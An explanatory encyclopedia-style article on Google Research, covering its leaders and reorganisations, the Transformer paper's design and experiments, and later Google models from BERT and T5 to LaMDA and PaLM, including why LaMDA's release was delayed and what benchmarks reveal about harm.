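# Google Research and Its Responsible AI Work

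## What Google Research is and who has led it

Google Research is the computer science research division of Google, which is owned by Alphabet. It is based in Mountain View, California. Its staff study machine learning (programs that improve from data), algorithms, quantum computing, and the use of AI in health, climate and education. Google researchers wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, and others in the division built Google's language models up to PaLM in 2022.

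For years the division also housed much of Google's research on the fairness, privacy and safety of AI. That work led to a public dispute in 2020 and 2021, during which Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the co-leads of its Ethical AI team, left the company. Between 2023 and 2026 Google moved its main AI team and several responsibility teams out of the division, so the name Google Research refers to a different group of people in 2026 than in 2019.

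### A research division inside a product company

Google Research says its mission is to "drive breakthroughs that benefit society, businesses, and Google products". Product teams, such as the one behind the Chrome browser, maintain services that people use every day, while research teams usually produce papers, sometimes with a dataset, open code or a prototype. Google Research publishes hundreds of papers a year and works with universities and non-governmental organisations as well as the rest of the company.

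Some of Google Research's results reach products. *Yossi Matias*, the staff profile of the division's current head, gives the example of generative UI, a technique in which a model builds a small interactive page to answer a question. Google launched it in the Gemini app and Search. Whole teams can also move into product groups. In April 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced in *Building for our AI future*, a note to employees, that the researchers working on computational photography and on AI that runs on the device itself would join a new product group, Platforms & Devices.

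Google Research is harder to distinguish from Google DeepMind. Google formed that unit in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, the British AI company it had bought in 2014, with Google Brain, until then the deep learning team of Google Research. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff that the new unit would develop the company's most capable general AI systems under Hassabis. A year later, Pichai moved the remaining model-building teams there as well, because he wanted the work that uses the most computing power in one place. By August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*, the head of Google DeepMind oversaw the Gemini models, frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer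 teams.

Google Research still works on language models. In a second profile, *Yossi Matias*, Google credits his teams with foundational research on generative AI, particularly on how factually accurate and efficient models are. The division also works on models for particular uses, such as MedGemma for medicine and LearnLM for teaching. Broadly, Google DeepMind trains the large general models, while Google Research does the computer science around them and much of the work of applying them to science and public services.

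The label "Google AI", which Google announced in May 2017, adds some confusion because some reference sites now describe Google AI as a subsidiary of Google DeepMind. Google's own statements do not support applying that description to the research division. In notes from 2023 and 2024, Pichai placed Google Research outside Google DeepMind, with its own chain of command, and in the second he promised that the two would continue to collaborate. He did not mention a subsidiary called Google AI in either note.

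### What Google means by responsible AI

Responsible AI is Google's name for research and review meant to make AI fair, private, understandable, accurate and safe. This working definition is based on how the company uses the phrase. On its front page, Google Research says only that its methods rest on "responsible practices and thorough consideration", a description too broad to exclude much.

Pichai was more concrete in the 2024 note. He wanted to make AI products accurate, trustworthy and transparent through standard requirements that an AI feature must meet before launch and more "red team" testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. The phrase "responsible AI" covers both research and product review. A researcher may publish a paper on what it would mean for a lending model to treat two groups of applicants equally. Reviewers assess whether a particular product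 may launch, and outsiders seldom see their reasoning.

Google has also put the two kinds of staff in different groups. Pichai moved Google Research's responsible AI teams to Google DeepMind, "closer to where the models are built", and wrote that other responsibility teams had recently moved to Trust and Safety, a central group that tests and evaluates AI. Most of the public evidence comes from the research side.

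### The leaders

Google had research directors well before it had a large AI programme. Peter Norvig was one in the 2000s, and Alfred Spector ran research into the mid-2010s. John Giannandrea joined in 2010, when Google bought Metaweb, whose technology contributed to the Knowledge Graph, Google's store of facts about people, places and things. He ran both search and AI from 2016.

In April 2018 Giannandrea left for Apple and Google divided his job. Ben Gomes took over search. Jeff Dean, who already led Google Brain, also took over the AI unit, as reported in Search Engine Land's *Google's Ben Gomes expands role to head all of search*. Dean had been at Google for 19 years and had become known for his work on the systems underlying its products, including MapReduce, a method he co-designed for splitting a computation across many machines and combining the results. He ran the research division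 for five years. In April 2023 Pichai made him chief scientist to both Google Research and Google DeepMind, a post that did not include running the division. He left Google in August 2026 to start a new venture.

James Manyika took over in April 2023, when Google Research began to report to him alongside his existing Technology & Society teams. He had been a senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, and he also co-chaired the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

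A year later, in April 2024, Pichai appointed Yossi Matias as dedicated head of Google Research, reporting to Manyika. Matias had run Google's research and development centre in Israel since 2006, according to Globes' *Google Israel R&D head Yossi Matias moving to global role*. A computer scientist by training, he shared the Gödel Prize, a leading award in theoretical computer science, for work on streaming algorithms, which summarise data as it arrives when there is too much to store. He also spent more than a decade in the leadership of Google Search, where he worked on Autocomplete and Google Trends.

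Matias very probably still reports to Manyika after the reshuffle of August 2026, but this is an inference from sources about Manyika's role. Google's two profiles of Matias give his title but don't name his superior. Google's *Featured authors*, which already has the new titles from August, lists Manyika as senior vice president for Research, Labs, Technology & Society. *Commissioner — James Manyika*, a biography from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, credits him with leading Google Research, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *James M. Manyika* adds that Manyika reports to the chief executive.

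### The mandate since 2024

When Google Brain left, Pichai listed the fields that Google Research would keep: algorithms and theory, privacy and security, quantum computing, health, climate and sustainability, and responsible AI. In April 2024 he replaced that list with three areas: computing systems, including quantum computing (machines that calculate with the states of quantum particles); foundational machine learning and algorithms; and applied science and society. Health and climate fit easily under the third. Privacy and responsible AI are no longer listed separately, although Google Research still counts "responsible human-centric technology" among its domains.

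The division's blog gives some idea of the work under this mandate. Google Research published twelve posts between 14 October and 13 November 2026. Four concern health: tuberculosis screening, AI-assisted ultrasound in maternal care, and two uses of wearable sensors, one to detect signs of high blood pressure and one to profile the risk of heart, kidney and metabolic disease. Two cover AI agents in science and engineering, including automated biology laboratories. The others range from geospatial agents to a tool for exploring the world's languages, and one, on 27 October, presents a method that might let language models keep what they know as they continue to learn. No title mentions quantum computing. Companies choose what to publicise on their blogs, so the count is weak evidence of where the division's staff and money go, but the emphasis on applied health work matches the third area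 of the mandate.

Five teams or fields recur in the division's published work. Google calls health and privacy fields rather than single teams, so their rows show the dates when Google named them.

| Team or field | Subject | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers | Began in 2011; left for Google DeepMind in April 2023 |
| Ethical AI | Bias and social harm in AI systems | Gebru co-led it until December 2020, Mitchell until February 2021 |
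| PAIR (People + AI Research) | How people use and understand AI | Began in 2017; one of the responsible AI teams inside Google Research in 2023 |
| Health | Medical AI and its trials with doctors and patients | On Pichai's list of April 2023; under Matias in 2026 |
| Privacy | Computing on personal data without exposing individuals | On Pichai's list of April 2023, together with security; no separate mention in the three areas of April 2024 |

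### Whose work a paper is

Because teams have moved so often, credit for a paper depends on when it was published. A paper counts as Google Research's work if its authors listed as their affiliation Google Research or a team that was then part of it. A Google Brain paper from 2021 is therefore Google Research work, even though the team later moved. If the same people published a paper from Google DeepMind in 2024, that paper belongs to Google DeepMind. Papers written with authors from a university, a hospital or Google DeepMind are joint work, and the partners should be named. Some papers list only "Google" as the affiliation, and these should be credited to Google researchers.

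Applying the rule requires the paper itself, because Google Research's staff profiles list publications with co-authors' names but not their employers. An entry there shows little more than that a member of the division took part. The rule is also imperfect. Research can take a year or more, so a paper that appears just after a reorganisation may list the new affiliation for work its authors did under the old one.

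### Terms and kinds of study

In machine learning, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. For example, the formula price = *a* × area + *b*, fitted to a list of house sales, is a very small model with two parameters, *a* and *b*. Training sets these parameters. The computer makes a prediction, measures its error against the known answer, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many examples. Large language models work on the same principle with billions of parameters. They predict the next token in a text, or a missing one. A token is a word or part of a word, and a long word may take up three or four tokens.

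A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models on equal terms. A recent example is LocQA, from *Location Not Found* (2026), a paper listed on Matias's Google Research profile. It has 2,156 questions in 12 languages on subjects such as laws, dates and measurements. The right answer depends on the country, and the only clue to the country is the language of the question. For example, a Spanish question about a legal age limit could have one answer in Spain and another in Mexico. The researchers tested 32 models, which tended to give answers that fit the United States even when the question was in another language. This tendency was stronger in models that had gone through instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Among countries that share a language, the models more often gave answers that fit those with larger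 populations.

Free Press Journal's *We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate* reported that Google's Planetary Prediction Engine had forecast Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo with 83 percent accuracy. The figure in the researchers' abstract is for recall, the share of real cases that a system finds. Over five weekly forecasts, 15 of the 18 newly affected health zones were among the ten that the engine ranked highest. Recall does not count false alarms. If the engine put forward ten zones each week, 35 of its 50 picks were not newly affected. Its lead over the best public modelling was about ten percentage points, or roughly two zones.

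Google's researchers rely on four kinds of study. One is the experiment, in which they change one thing, hold the rest steady and compare the results. A 2026 test of AMIE, Google's conversational medical system, compared 30 primary care doctors on video with video and text versions of AMIE, using 15 actors as patients and 100 clinical scenarios. Clinical evaluators rated the video version as good as or better than the doctors at history-taking, diagnosis and management, while the actors preferred the doctors for rapport. Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute such differences to the doctor or system consulted, but the test cannot show how sick people in a clinic would fare.

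A proof derives a conclusion from stated assumptions, and the conclusion holds in every case that meets them. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change what a computation reveals, rests on such proofs, and the protection can fail if the software departs from the assumptions. Surveys ask many people the same questions, and interviews ask a few people more open ones. Both record what people report about themselves, which can differ from what they do, and the answers depend heavily on whom the researchers chose to ask.

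In a field study between April and November 2025, 98 patients talked to the AMIE system and then saw their own doctor at a real urgent-care appointment. Physicians watched the conversations and could step in, but none of the conversations met the criteria for being stopped. Alphabet paid for the study, which had no comparison group. The result is evidence that such conversations are workable under supervision, but it doesn't show whether the patients received better care.

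## The Transformer: how it works and what the 2017 experiments showed

The Transformer began in 2017 as a design for machine translation. Its central part is attention, a calculation that updates the representation of each token with information from all the other tokens at once. Most leading translation systems of 2016 processed text one token at a time, which made them slow to train and weak at linking words far apart.

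### Recurrent networks and earlier work on attention

Most of those systems were recurrent neural networks. Such a network keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, as a running summary of the text so far. At each token it computes a new hidden state from the previous one and the token itself, so it cannot compute the tenth state before the ninth. *Deep Learning for Physicists*, an introduction to the subject, explains that training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, however many processors are available. Researchers train networks on graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast because they do many calculations in parallel, but a recurrent network allows little parallel computation within one sentence.

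Recurrent networks also had difficulty connecting distant words. Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, the post that announced the design on Google's research blog, gave the example of a sentence that begins "I arrived at the bank after crossing the". Whether "bank" means a river's edge or a financial institution depends on whether the last word is "river" or "road". A recurrent network has to process every word in between, one at a time, before it can determine the meaning, and the more steps a decision takes, the harder it is for the network to learn. Convolutional networks, which compute each position from a window of its neighbours, avoided most of this sequential processing, but the number of steps they needed to connect two words still grew with the distance between them.

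In 2014, three years before the Transformer, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation system so that the system could draw on any part of the source sentence as it produced each word of the translation. Other groups then used self-attention, which compares the tokens of a single text with one another, for reading comprehension and summarisation. Nearly all of them kept a recurrent network, though a 2016 model by Ankur Parikh, Jakob Uszkoreit and two colleagues was one of the few exceptions. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues removed the recurrent network from translation and relied on attention instead.

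### One attention step

The model first gives each token a vector, a list of 512 numbers learned in training. It then multiplies this vector by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The query represents the kind of information to look for, the key represents the kind the token contains, and the value represents the information itself. These descriptions are loose because training sets the numbers and nobody assigns them meanings.

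To update one token, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token: it multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. A larger dot product means a better match. The full calculation is

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

The rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, so *QK*ᵀ is a table of every query's dot product with every key. Each key has *d*ₖ entries. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by its row's total, which turns every row into positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying by *V* then gives each token a weighted average of the values.

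An example with made-up numbers shows the arithmetic. The text is "the river bank", each vector has two entries, and the model is updating "bank", whose query is (2, 0).

| Token | Key | Value | Dot product with the query | Divided by √2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |
| river | (2, 1) | (0, 4) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.768 |
| bank | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.187 |

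For the weights, *e* to the power of 0, 2.83 and 1.41 gives 1, 16.92 and 4.11, which add up to 22.03. The weight of "river" is 16.92 / 22.03, or 0.768. The new vector for "bank" is then

0.045 × (1, 1) + 0.768 × (0, 4) + 0.187 × (2, 2) = (0.42, 3.49)

Suppose the first entry of a value measured a connection with money and the second a connection with water. The value of "bank" alone, (2, 2), would be connected equally with both, while the result would be connected much more strongly with water. Entries in a real model seldom have such clear meanings. The computer updates "the" and "river" in the same operation as "bank", using nine dot products in all, so no token's update depends on another being finished first.

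Dividing by √*d*ₖ keeps the scores from growing too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*ₖ, so its typical size is √*d*ₖ, or 8 for the paper's keys of length 64. A token whose score is 8 higher than the next one's gets about 3,000 times as much weight. After the division, the gap is 1 and the token gets only 2.7 times as much. When softmax puts almost all the weight on one token, small changes in the scores barely affect the output, so training gets little signal about how to adjust them. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why unscaled dot products had earlier been found to do worse with long keys than Bahdanau's method, which scores each match with a small neural network. Vaswani's team preferred dot products because computers multiply matrices quickly.

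Attention compares each token with every token in the sentence, so a sentence of 50 tokens needs 2,500 comparisons and one of 100 tokens needs 10,000. For *n* tokens with vectors of length *d*, the computation per layer grows as *n*²*d* for attention and as *nd*² for a recurrent layer. At 50 tokens and vectors of 512 entries, that is about 1.3 million operations against 13.1 million, ignoring constant factors. Attention therefore needs less computation for sentences, but more once the text has more tokens than the vector has entries. The researchers already suggested restricting attention to a neighbourhood of each token for long texts.

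### Heads, positions and layers

A single attention step averages together the different kinds of information a token might need. The Transformer therefore runs eight attention steps in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned matrices and with vectors of 64 entries instead of 512. It joins the eight results and multiplies them by one more matrix. Because each head uses shorter vectors, the total computation is close to that of one full-size head.

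Different attention heads appeared to learn different tasks. In one of Uszkoreit's examples, the English word "it" refers to an animal in one sentence and a street in another, so the French translation needs a different gender in each. One head shifted its weight between the two nouns accordingly, and the Transformer translated both sentences correctly where Google Translate did not. The researchers chose these examples themselves, so they don't show how often heads behave this clearly.

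Attention alone ignores word order. If the tokens of "dog bites man" changed places, each would still get the same weighted average. The model therefore adds a position encoding to each token's vector at the start. The encoding consists of sine and cosine values with wavelengths from 2π to 10,000 × 2π, which give each position its own pattern. The researchers chose these functions because the encoding of a position a fixed number of steps away is a linear function of the current position's encoding, which they thought would make relative positions easy to learn.

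The network has two halves, as most translation systems did at the time. The first half, the encoder, processes the source sentence in six identical layers. Each layer applies attention and then a small feed-forward network, which handles every position separately. The feed-forward network expands each position's vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative numbers to zero and reduces the vector to 512 again. After both the attention and the feed-forward network, the layer adds the input back to the output and rescales the sum, a common way of keeping deep networks trainable.

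The decoder, also six layers deep, produces the translation. Each of its layers has an attention step that the encoder lacks, which takes queries from the decoder and keys and values from the encoder. This step gives the decoder access to the source sentence. The decoder's self-attention, unlike the encoder's, covers only the words before the current position. The model sets the scores of all later words to minus infinity, so softmax gives them a weight of zero. Without this mask, the model could copy the next word during training, when it is given the full translation.

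The mask also lets the model train on all positions of a translation at once. When it translates a new sentence, however, it still has to produce one token at a time, and the researchers listed making generation less sequential among their goals for later work.

### The translation experiments

The researchers trained the Transformer on two standard datasets from the 2014 edition of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. The English–German dataset had about 4.5 million sentence pairs, and the English–French dataset had 36 million. On one machine with eight GPUs, training took 12 hours for the base model, which had 65 million parameters, and three and a half days for a larger model with 213 million.

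"Attention Is All You Need" reports translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that compares a machine's output with a human translation. BLEU calculates the share of the output's single words and runs of two, three and four words that also occur in the human version, takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score of translations that are too short. If the human translation is "the cat sat on the mat" and the machine produces "the cat sat on a mat", five of the six words match, as do three of five pairs, two of four triples and one of three runs of four. The BLEU score is then about 54. Changing one article lowers the score by 46 points, which is why good systems score far below 100. Researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set, where the effects of such small differences partly average out.

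The table compares the Transformer with the strongest systems in the paper. An ensemble is a group of separately trained models that combine their predictions. Computation is in units of 10¹⁸ operations.

| System | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Computation, German | Computation, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (Google's recurrent system of 2016) | 24.6 | 39.92 | 23 | 140 |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 | 150 |
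| MoE (mixture of experts) | 26.03 | 40.56 | 20 | 120 |
| Best ensemble (ConvS2S) | 26.36 | 41.29 | 77 | 1,200 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.0 | 23 | 23 |

The German result is the strongest. The big model beat the best ensemble by two BLEU points. The base model also beat that ensemble, using about a third of the computation of the rival that needed the least. The big model used as much computation as GNMT, though, so it saved computation on German only compared with the ensembles. The computation figures are estimates, calculated by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each type of GPU.

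The French results are less clear. The base model scored below every rival in the table. For the big model, the version that Vaswani and colleagues published in the conference proceedings gives 41.0 throughout, which beats every other individual model but not the best ensemble. A later revision gives 41.8 in its abstract and results table, which would also beat the ensemble, but leaves 41.0 in the running text. The abstract on the proceedings website describes a model with 165 million parameters and gives a third pair of scores, 27.5 for German and 41.1 for French.

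The size of these gaps matters because BLEU scores depend on how researchers prepare the text. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) rescored the output of one system under several common settings and found differences of up to 1.8 points, with a spread of 0.8 for English to German. He could not determine the exact settings behind the scores of the Transformer paper or several other well-known papers. French scores vary too. *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (2014) gives the best earlier system 35.8 under one convention and 37.0 under another, on the same test set. The Transformer's two-point lead in German is larger than these variations, but its lead over the best single French system, less than half a point, is smaller.

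### Changing one part at a time

The researchers also trained variants of the base model on English–German translation and scored them on a separate set of sentences. The unchanged model scored 25.8.

| Change to the base model | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One attention head in place of eight | 24.9 |
| 32 heads | 25.4 |
| Keys of length 16 in place of 64 | 25.1 |
| Two layers in place of six | 23.7 |
| Learned position vectors in place of sines and cosines | 25.7 |
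| No dropout | 24.6 |
| No label smoothing | 25.3 |

Changing the number of layers affected the scores most, while changing the position encoding made almost no difference. "Attention Is All You Need" reports one score for each variant and doesn't estimate how much scores vary between training runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence.

The last two rows concern training methods. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training so that it relies less on any single part, and label smoothing trains the model to be slightly less certain of the right word. Removing dropout lowered the score by 1.2 points, more than reducing the number of heads from eight to one. Neither method depends on attention, so a recurrent network could use both, but none of the variants replaced attention with a recurrent network while keeping the same training methods.

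*The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018), a Google paper co-written by two of the Transformer's creators, Llion Jones and Niki Parmar, applied the newer training and modelling techniques to a recurrent network. That network beat the Transformer on both translation tasks, and hybrids of the two designs did better still. Some of the quality gain reported in 2017 therefore probably came from how the model was trained. The gain in training speed has a firmer basis because it follows from the design. An attention layer can process all positions at once, while a recurrent layer cannot.

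The 2017 experiments provide little evidence about general language ability. The only test outside translation, which the researchers added in a later revision, was constituency parsing, or dividing an English sentence into its nested phrases. A four-layer Transformer trained on about 40,000 sentences scored 91.3 on F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's phrases that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct phrases that the model finds). The best rival with the same training data scored 91.7. With some 17 million more sentences, the Transformer reached 92.7. That is a good result for a model the researchers had barely adjusted for parsing, but parsing is a narrow task with a known right answer. The researchers did not test whether a Transformer could answer questions, write an essay or use training on one task to learn another.

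### The authors, and the design since 2017

Eight people contributed equally to "Attention Is All You Need", which lists them in random order. The paper counts as Google Research's work, and Aidan Gomez did his part at Google Brain. His listed affiliation with the University of Toronto also makes it formally a joint paper with the university. VentureBeat reported the jobs that all eight held in March 2024.

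| Author | Affiliation in the paper | Main contribution | Post in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashish Vaswani | Google Brain | Built the first Transformers with Polosukhin | Chief executive, Essential AI |
| Noam Shazeer | Google Brain | Proposed the scaling, the multiple heads and the position encoding | Chief executive, Character.AI |
| Niki Parmar | Google Research | Built and tuned many of the variants | Co-founder, Essential AI |
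| Jakob Uszkoreit | Google Research | Proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention | Chief executive, Inceptive |
| Llion Jones | Google Research | Wrote the initial code and the visualisations | Chief technology officer, Sakana AI |
| Aidan Gomez | University of Toronto | Built the tensor2tensor software with Kaiser | Chief executive, Cohere |
| Łukasz Kaiser | Google Brain | Built the tensor2tensor software with Gomez | Researcher, OpenAI |
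| Illia Polosukhin | None (worked at Google Research) | Built the first Transformers with Vaswani | Co-founder, NEAR Protocol |

By then other researchers had cited the paper more than 100,000 times, according to NVIDIA, the chip maker that brought seven of the eight together at a conference that month. Their design was being used far beyond translation, in Google's BERT and PaLM and most large language models since. Developers have kept attention but changed much of the rest of the design. Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA released in 2026, combines Transformer layers, which recall facts precisely from a long text, with Mamba layers, which process long texts with less computation.

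Two of the eight changed employers in June 2026. Nvidia hired Vaswani along with the Essential AI team, and Shazeer left Google for OpenAI. Shazeer had also left Google in 2021, then returned in 2024 to co-lead the Gemini models, under a deal that The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint* put at $2.7 billion. He left again shortly after he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing allocation in favour of another project, as Mint's *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reported. At OpenAI he leads research on model architecture, including the search for what might follow the Transformer.

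## From BERT to PaLM, and the model research that stayed

Between 2018 and 2022, Google researchers turned the Transformer from a translation system into a foundation model, a large model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Newer models have beaten all the scores from those years, but most of the methods are still in use.

### BERT, T5 and Switch Transformer

Labelled examples are expensive to produce, while ordinary text is plentiful. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) asked whether a network could learn about language from plain text and then need only a little labelled data for each task. They kept the encoder half of the Transformer and trained it to predict 15 percent of the tokens in a text, after replacing most of those tokens with a blank, swapping a few for random ones and leaving a few alone. To fill the gap in "she poured the ___ into a cup",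 the model could use the words on both sides. GPT, which OpenAI had published four months earlier, predicted each word only from the words before it.

The larger version of BERT had 340 million parameters and was trained on about 3.3 billion words from Wikipedia and books. To adapt it to a task, the researchers added one output layer and briefly trained the whole network on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, BERT raised the best score from 72.8 to 80.5. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, an ensemble of BERT models reached an F1 score of 93.2, compared with 91.2 for people.

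One comparison tested BERT's main idea, reading text in both directions. A smaller BERT scored 88.5 on SQuAD, and the same network trained only from left to right scored 77.8. The left-to-right version also lacked a second training task, deciding whether one passage followed another, but dropping that task alone lowered the score by less than a point. Most of the gap therefore came from reading in both directions. In October 2019 Google began using BERT in Search, for about one in ten English queries in the United States.

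By then many groups were varying the method, each with different data and model sizes, so it was hard to tell which changes mattered. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, the paper that introduced T5. They gave every task text as input and text as output. For a translation, the input began with an instruction such as "translate English to German", and for a grammar check the model wrote "acceptable" or "not acceptable". They then changed one choice at a time, including the network's shape, the gap-filling exercise, the training data and the size.

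Many of the choices made little difference, but model size and training data mattered more. A filtered collection of web pages called C4, about 750 gigabytes, gave better results than the unfiltered version, which was eight times as large. The final T5 had 11 billion parameters and set records on 18 of 24 tasks, though not in translation. It scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE on which people scored 89.8. Systems from Microsoft and Google passed the human score in January 2021, and researchers moved on to harder tests.

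Larger models need more computation because every token passes through every parameter. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, tried to avoid this with a mixture of experts. They replaced the feed-forward network in some layers with many parallel copies, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to just one of them. Their largest model had 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts in each of these layers, but each token used only a small part of the parameters. If too many tokens are sent to the same expert, the layer doesn't process the surplus, so the researchers added a training penalty to spread tokens evenly.

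The largest Switch Transformer models trained about four times as fast as the largest T5. They did not beat T5 on SuperGLUE after fine-tuning, so the design saved computation more than it improved final quality. Many developers of large models have since adopted mixtures of experts.

### LaMDA: rating a chatbot

A conversation has no answer key. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, therefore relied on raters to judge the replies of a chatbot with 137 billion parameters, trained on 1.56 trillion words of web text and public dialogue. The ratings covered three areas:

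- Quality was the average of three judgements: whether a reply made sense, whether it was specific to the conversation and whether it was interesting.
- Safety meant that a reply broke none of a list of rules, which the researchers based on Google's AI Principles and which covered risks of harm, unfair bias and violent content, among others.
- Groundedness was the share of replies with factual claims whose claims an authoritative source supported.

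Raters also wrote and labelled the fine-tuning data, which amounted to less than 0.001 percent of the original training text. The same model learned to write replies and to predict how raters would score them. For each reply, it drafted several candidates, dropped those with a low predicted safety score and returned the best of the rest. It also learned to send queries to a search system and use the results to revise a draft.

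| Rating (percent of replies) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Makes sense | 80 | 92 |
| Specific | 50 | 79 |
| Interesting | 16 | 26 |
| Safe | 88 | 95 |
| Grounded | 58 | 73 |

The researchers also compared models of 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters. Quality rose with size even without fine-tuning, but safety barely changed. Even after fine-tuning, LaMDA's replies scored below human replies on safety and groundedness.

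### PaLM and chain-of-thought prompting

In *PaLM*, Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues (2022) tested whether scaling up language models further still improved their performance. They trained a decoder-only Transformer with 540 billion parameters on 780 billion tokens, using 6,144 of Google's own AI chips at once. For most tests, they put a few solved examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. In that setting, PaLM beat the previous best results on 28 of 29 English language tasks.

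PaLM's size came to look excessive. In March 2022, a week before it appeared, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that a fixed computing budget is best used to train a smaller model on more text, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, whereas PaLM had 1.4. Google made PaLM 2, its 2023 successor, considerably smaller, and replaced the PaLM line with the Gemini models at the end of that year.

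Chain-of-thought prompting needed no new training. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. An ordinary prompt shows a model several questions with their answers. Wei's team added the intermediate steps before each answer. For a question about a baker who has 12 rolls, sells 5 and bakes 8 more, the example would include 12 − 5 = 7 and 7 + 8 = 15. The team used eight such examples for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems from OpenAI.

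| Model | Parameters (billions) | Answers only (%) | With steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 |

The largest PaLM model tripled its score when the examples gave the steps before the answer. The gain disappeared when the steps came after the answer, which suggests that the model used them in reaching its answer. The researchers read 50 of LaMDA's correct solutions and found sound reasoning in 48, while the other two were right by chance. That is a small sample, and a sound written argument doesn't prove that the model's internal calculation followed it.

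In 2022, writing out reasoning steps seemed to help only very large models. Small models now benefit too, because developers train them to reason in steps. Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has less than a hundredth of PaLM's parameters. In tests that Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) ran for *Language Models Need Sleep*, it averaged 49.8 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students.

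### Why Google held LaMDA back

Google announced LaMDA in May 2021, but the public could not use it freely until March 2023, nearly four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google attributed the delay to caution. Eli Collins and Zoubin Ghahramani, who introduced the model on Google's blog, warned that language models can repeat biases, copy hateful speech and spread misleading information, and said that reducing those risks was their highest priority. In August 2022, Google let small groups in the United States try LaMDA in an app with a few set activities. That December, Jeff Dean told staff that Google had to move more conservatively than a start-up because mistakes would do more damage to its reputation, Jennifer Elias reported for CNBC.

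Google also had commercial reasons not to release a chatbot. Advertising brought in about four-fifths of Alphabet's revenue in 2021, much of it from links beside search results. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives users less reason to click those links, a conflict that Nico Grant and Cade Metz described in the New York Times in December 2022. Chatbots were also more expensive to run. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search.

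Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer pressed Google to allow wider access to the chatbot they had helped build, but executives refused, at least once on the grounds that it fell short of the company's safety and fairness standards, according to Miles Kruppa and Sam Schechner of the Wall Street Journal. Both left in 2021 and founded Character.AI.

The safety and groundedness ratings support the cautious explanation, but the timing supports the commercial one. Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on a lighter version of LaMDA, 68 days after ChatGPT appeared, and it had not published any new safety result that would explain the change. Competition evidently altered how Google weighed the risks, though this doesn't make its earlier caution insincere. Dean's worry also proved justified when Bard's first advertisement contained an error about the James Webb Space Telescope and Alphabet lost about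 $100 billion in market value in a day.

### What benchmark scores reveal about harm

Benchmarks can measure the effect of a change to a model. In the LaMDA experiment, researchers gave the model the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, so they could attribute the rise in safe replies from 88 to 95 percent to the fine-tuning. Benchmarks can also reveal faults before the public encounters them.

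They are much less useful for predicting how often harm will occur. At a million replies a day, a 5 percent failure rate would mean 50,000 unsafe replies, but only if users wrote messages like those in the test and judged the replies as the raters did. Even a perfect score leaves uncertainty. A model that would fail 3 in every 1,000 prompts has about a 5 percent chance of passing 1,000 without a failure, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. With millions of users, that failure rate still affects thousands of people.

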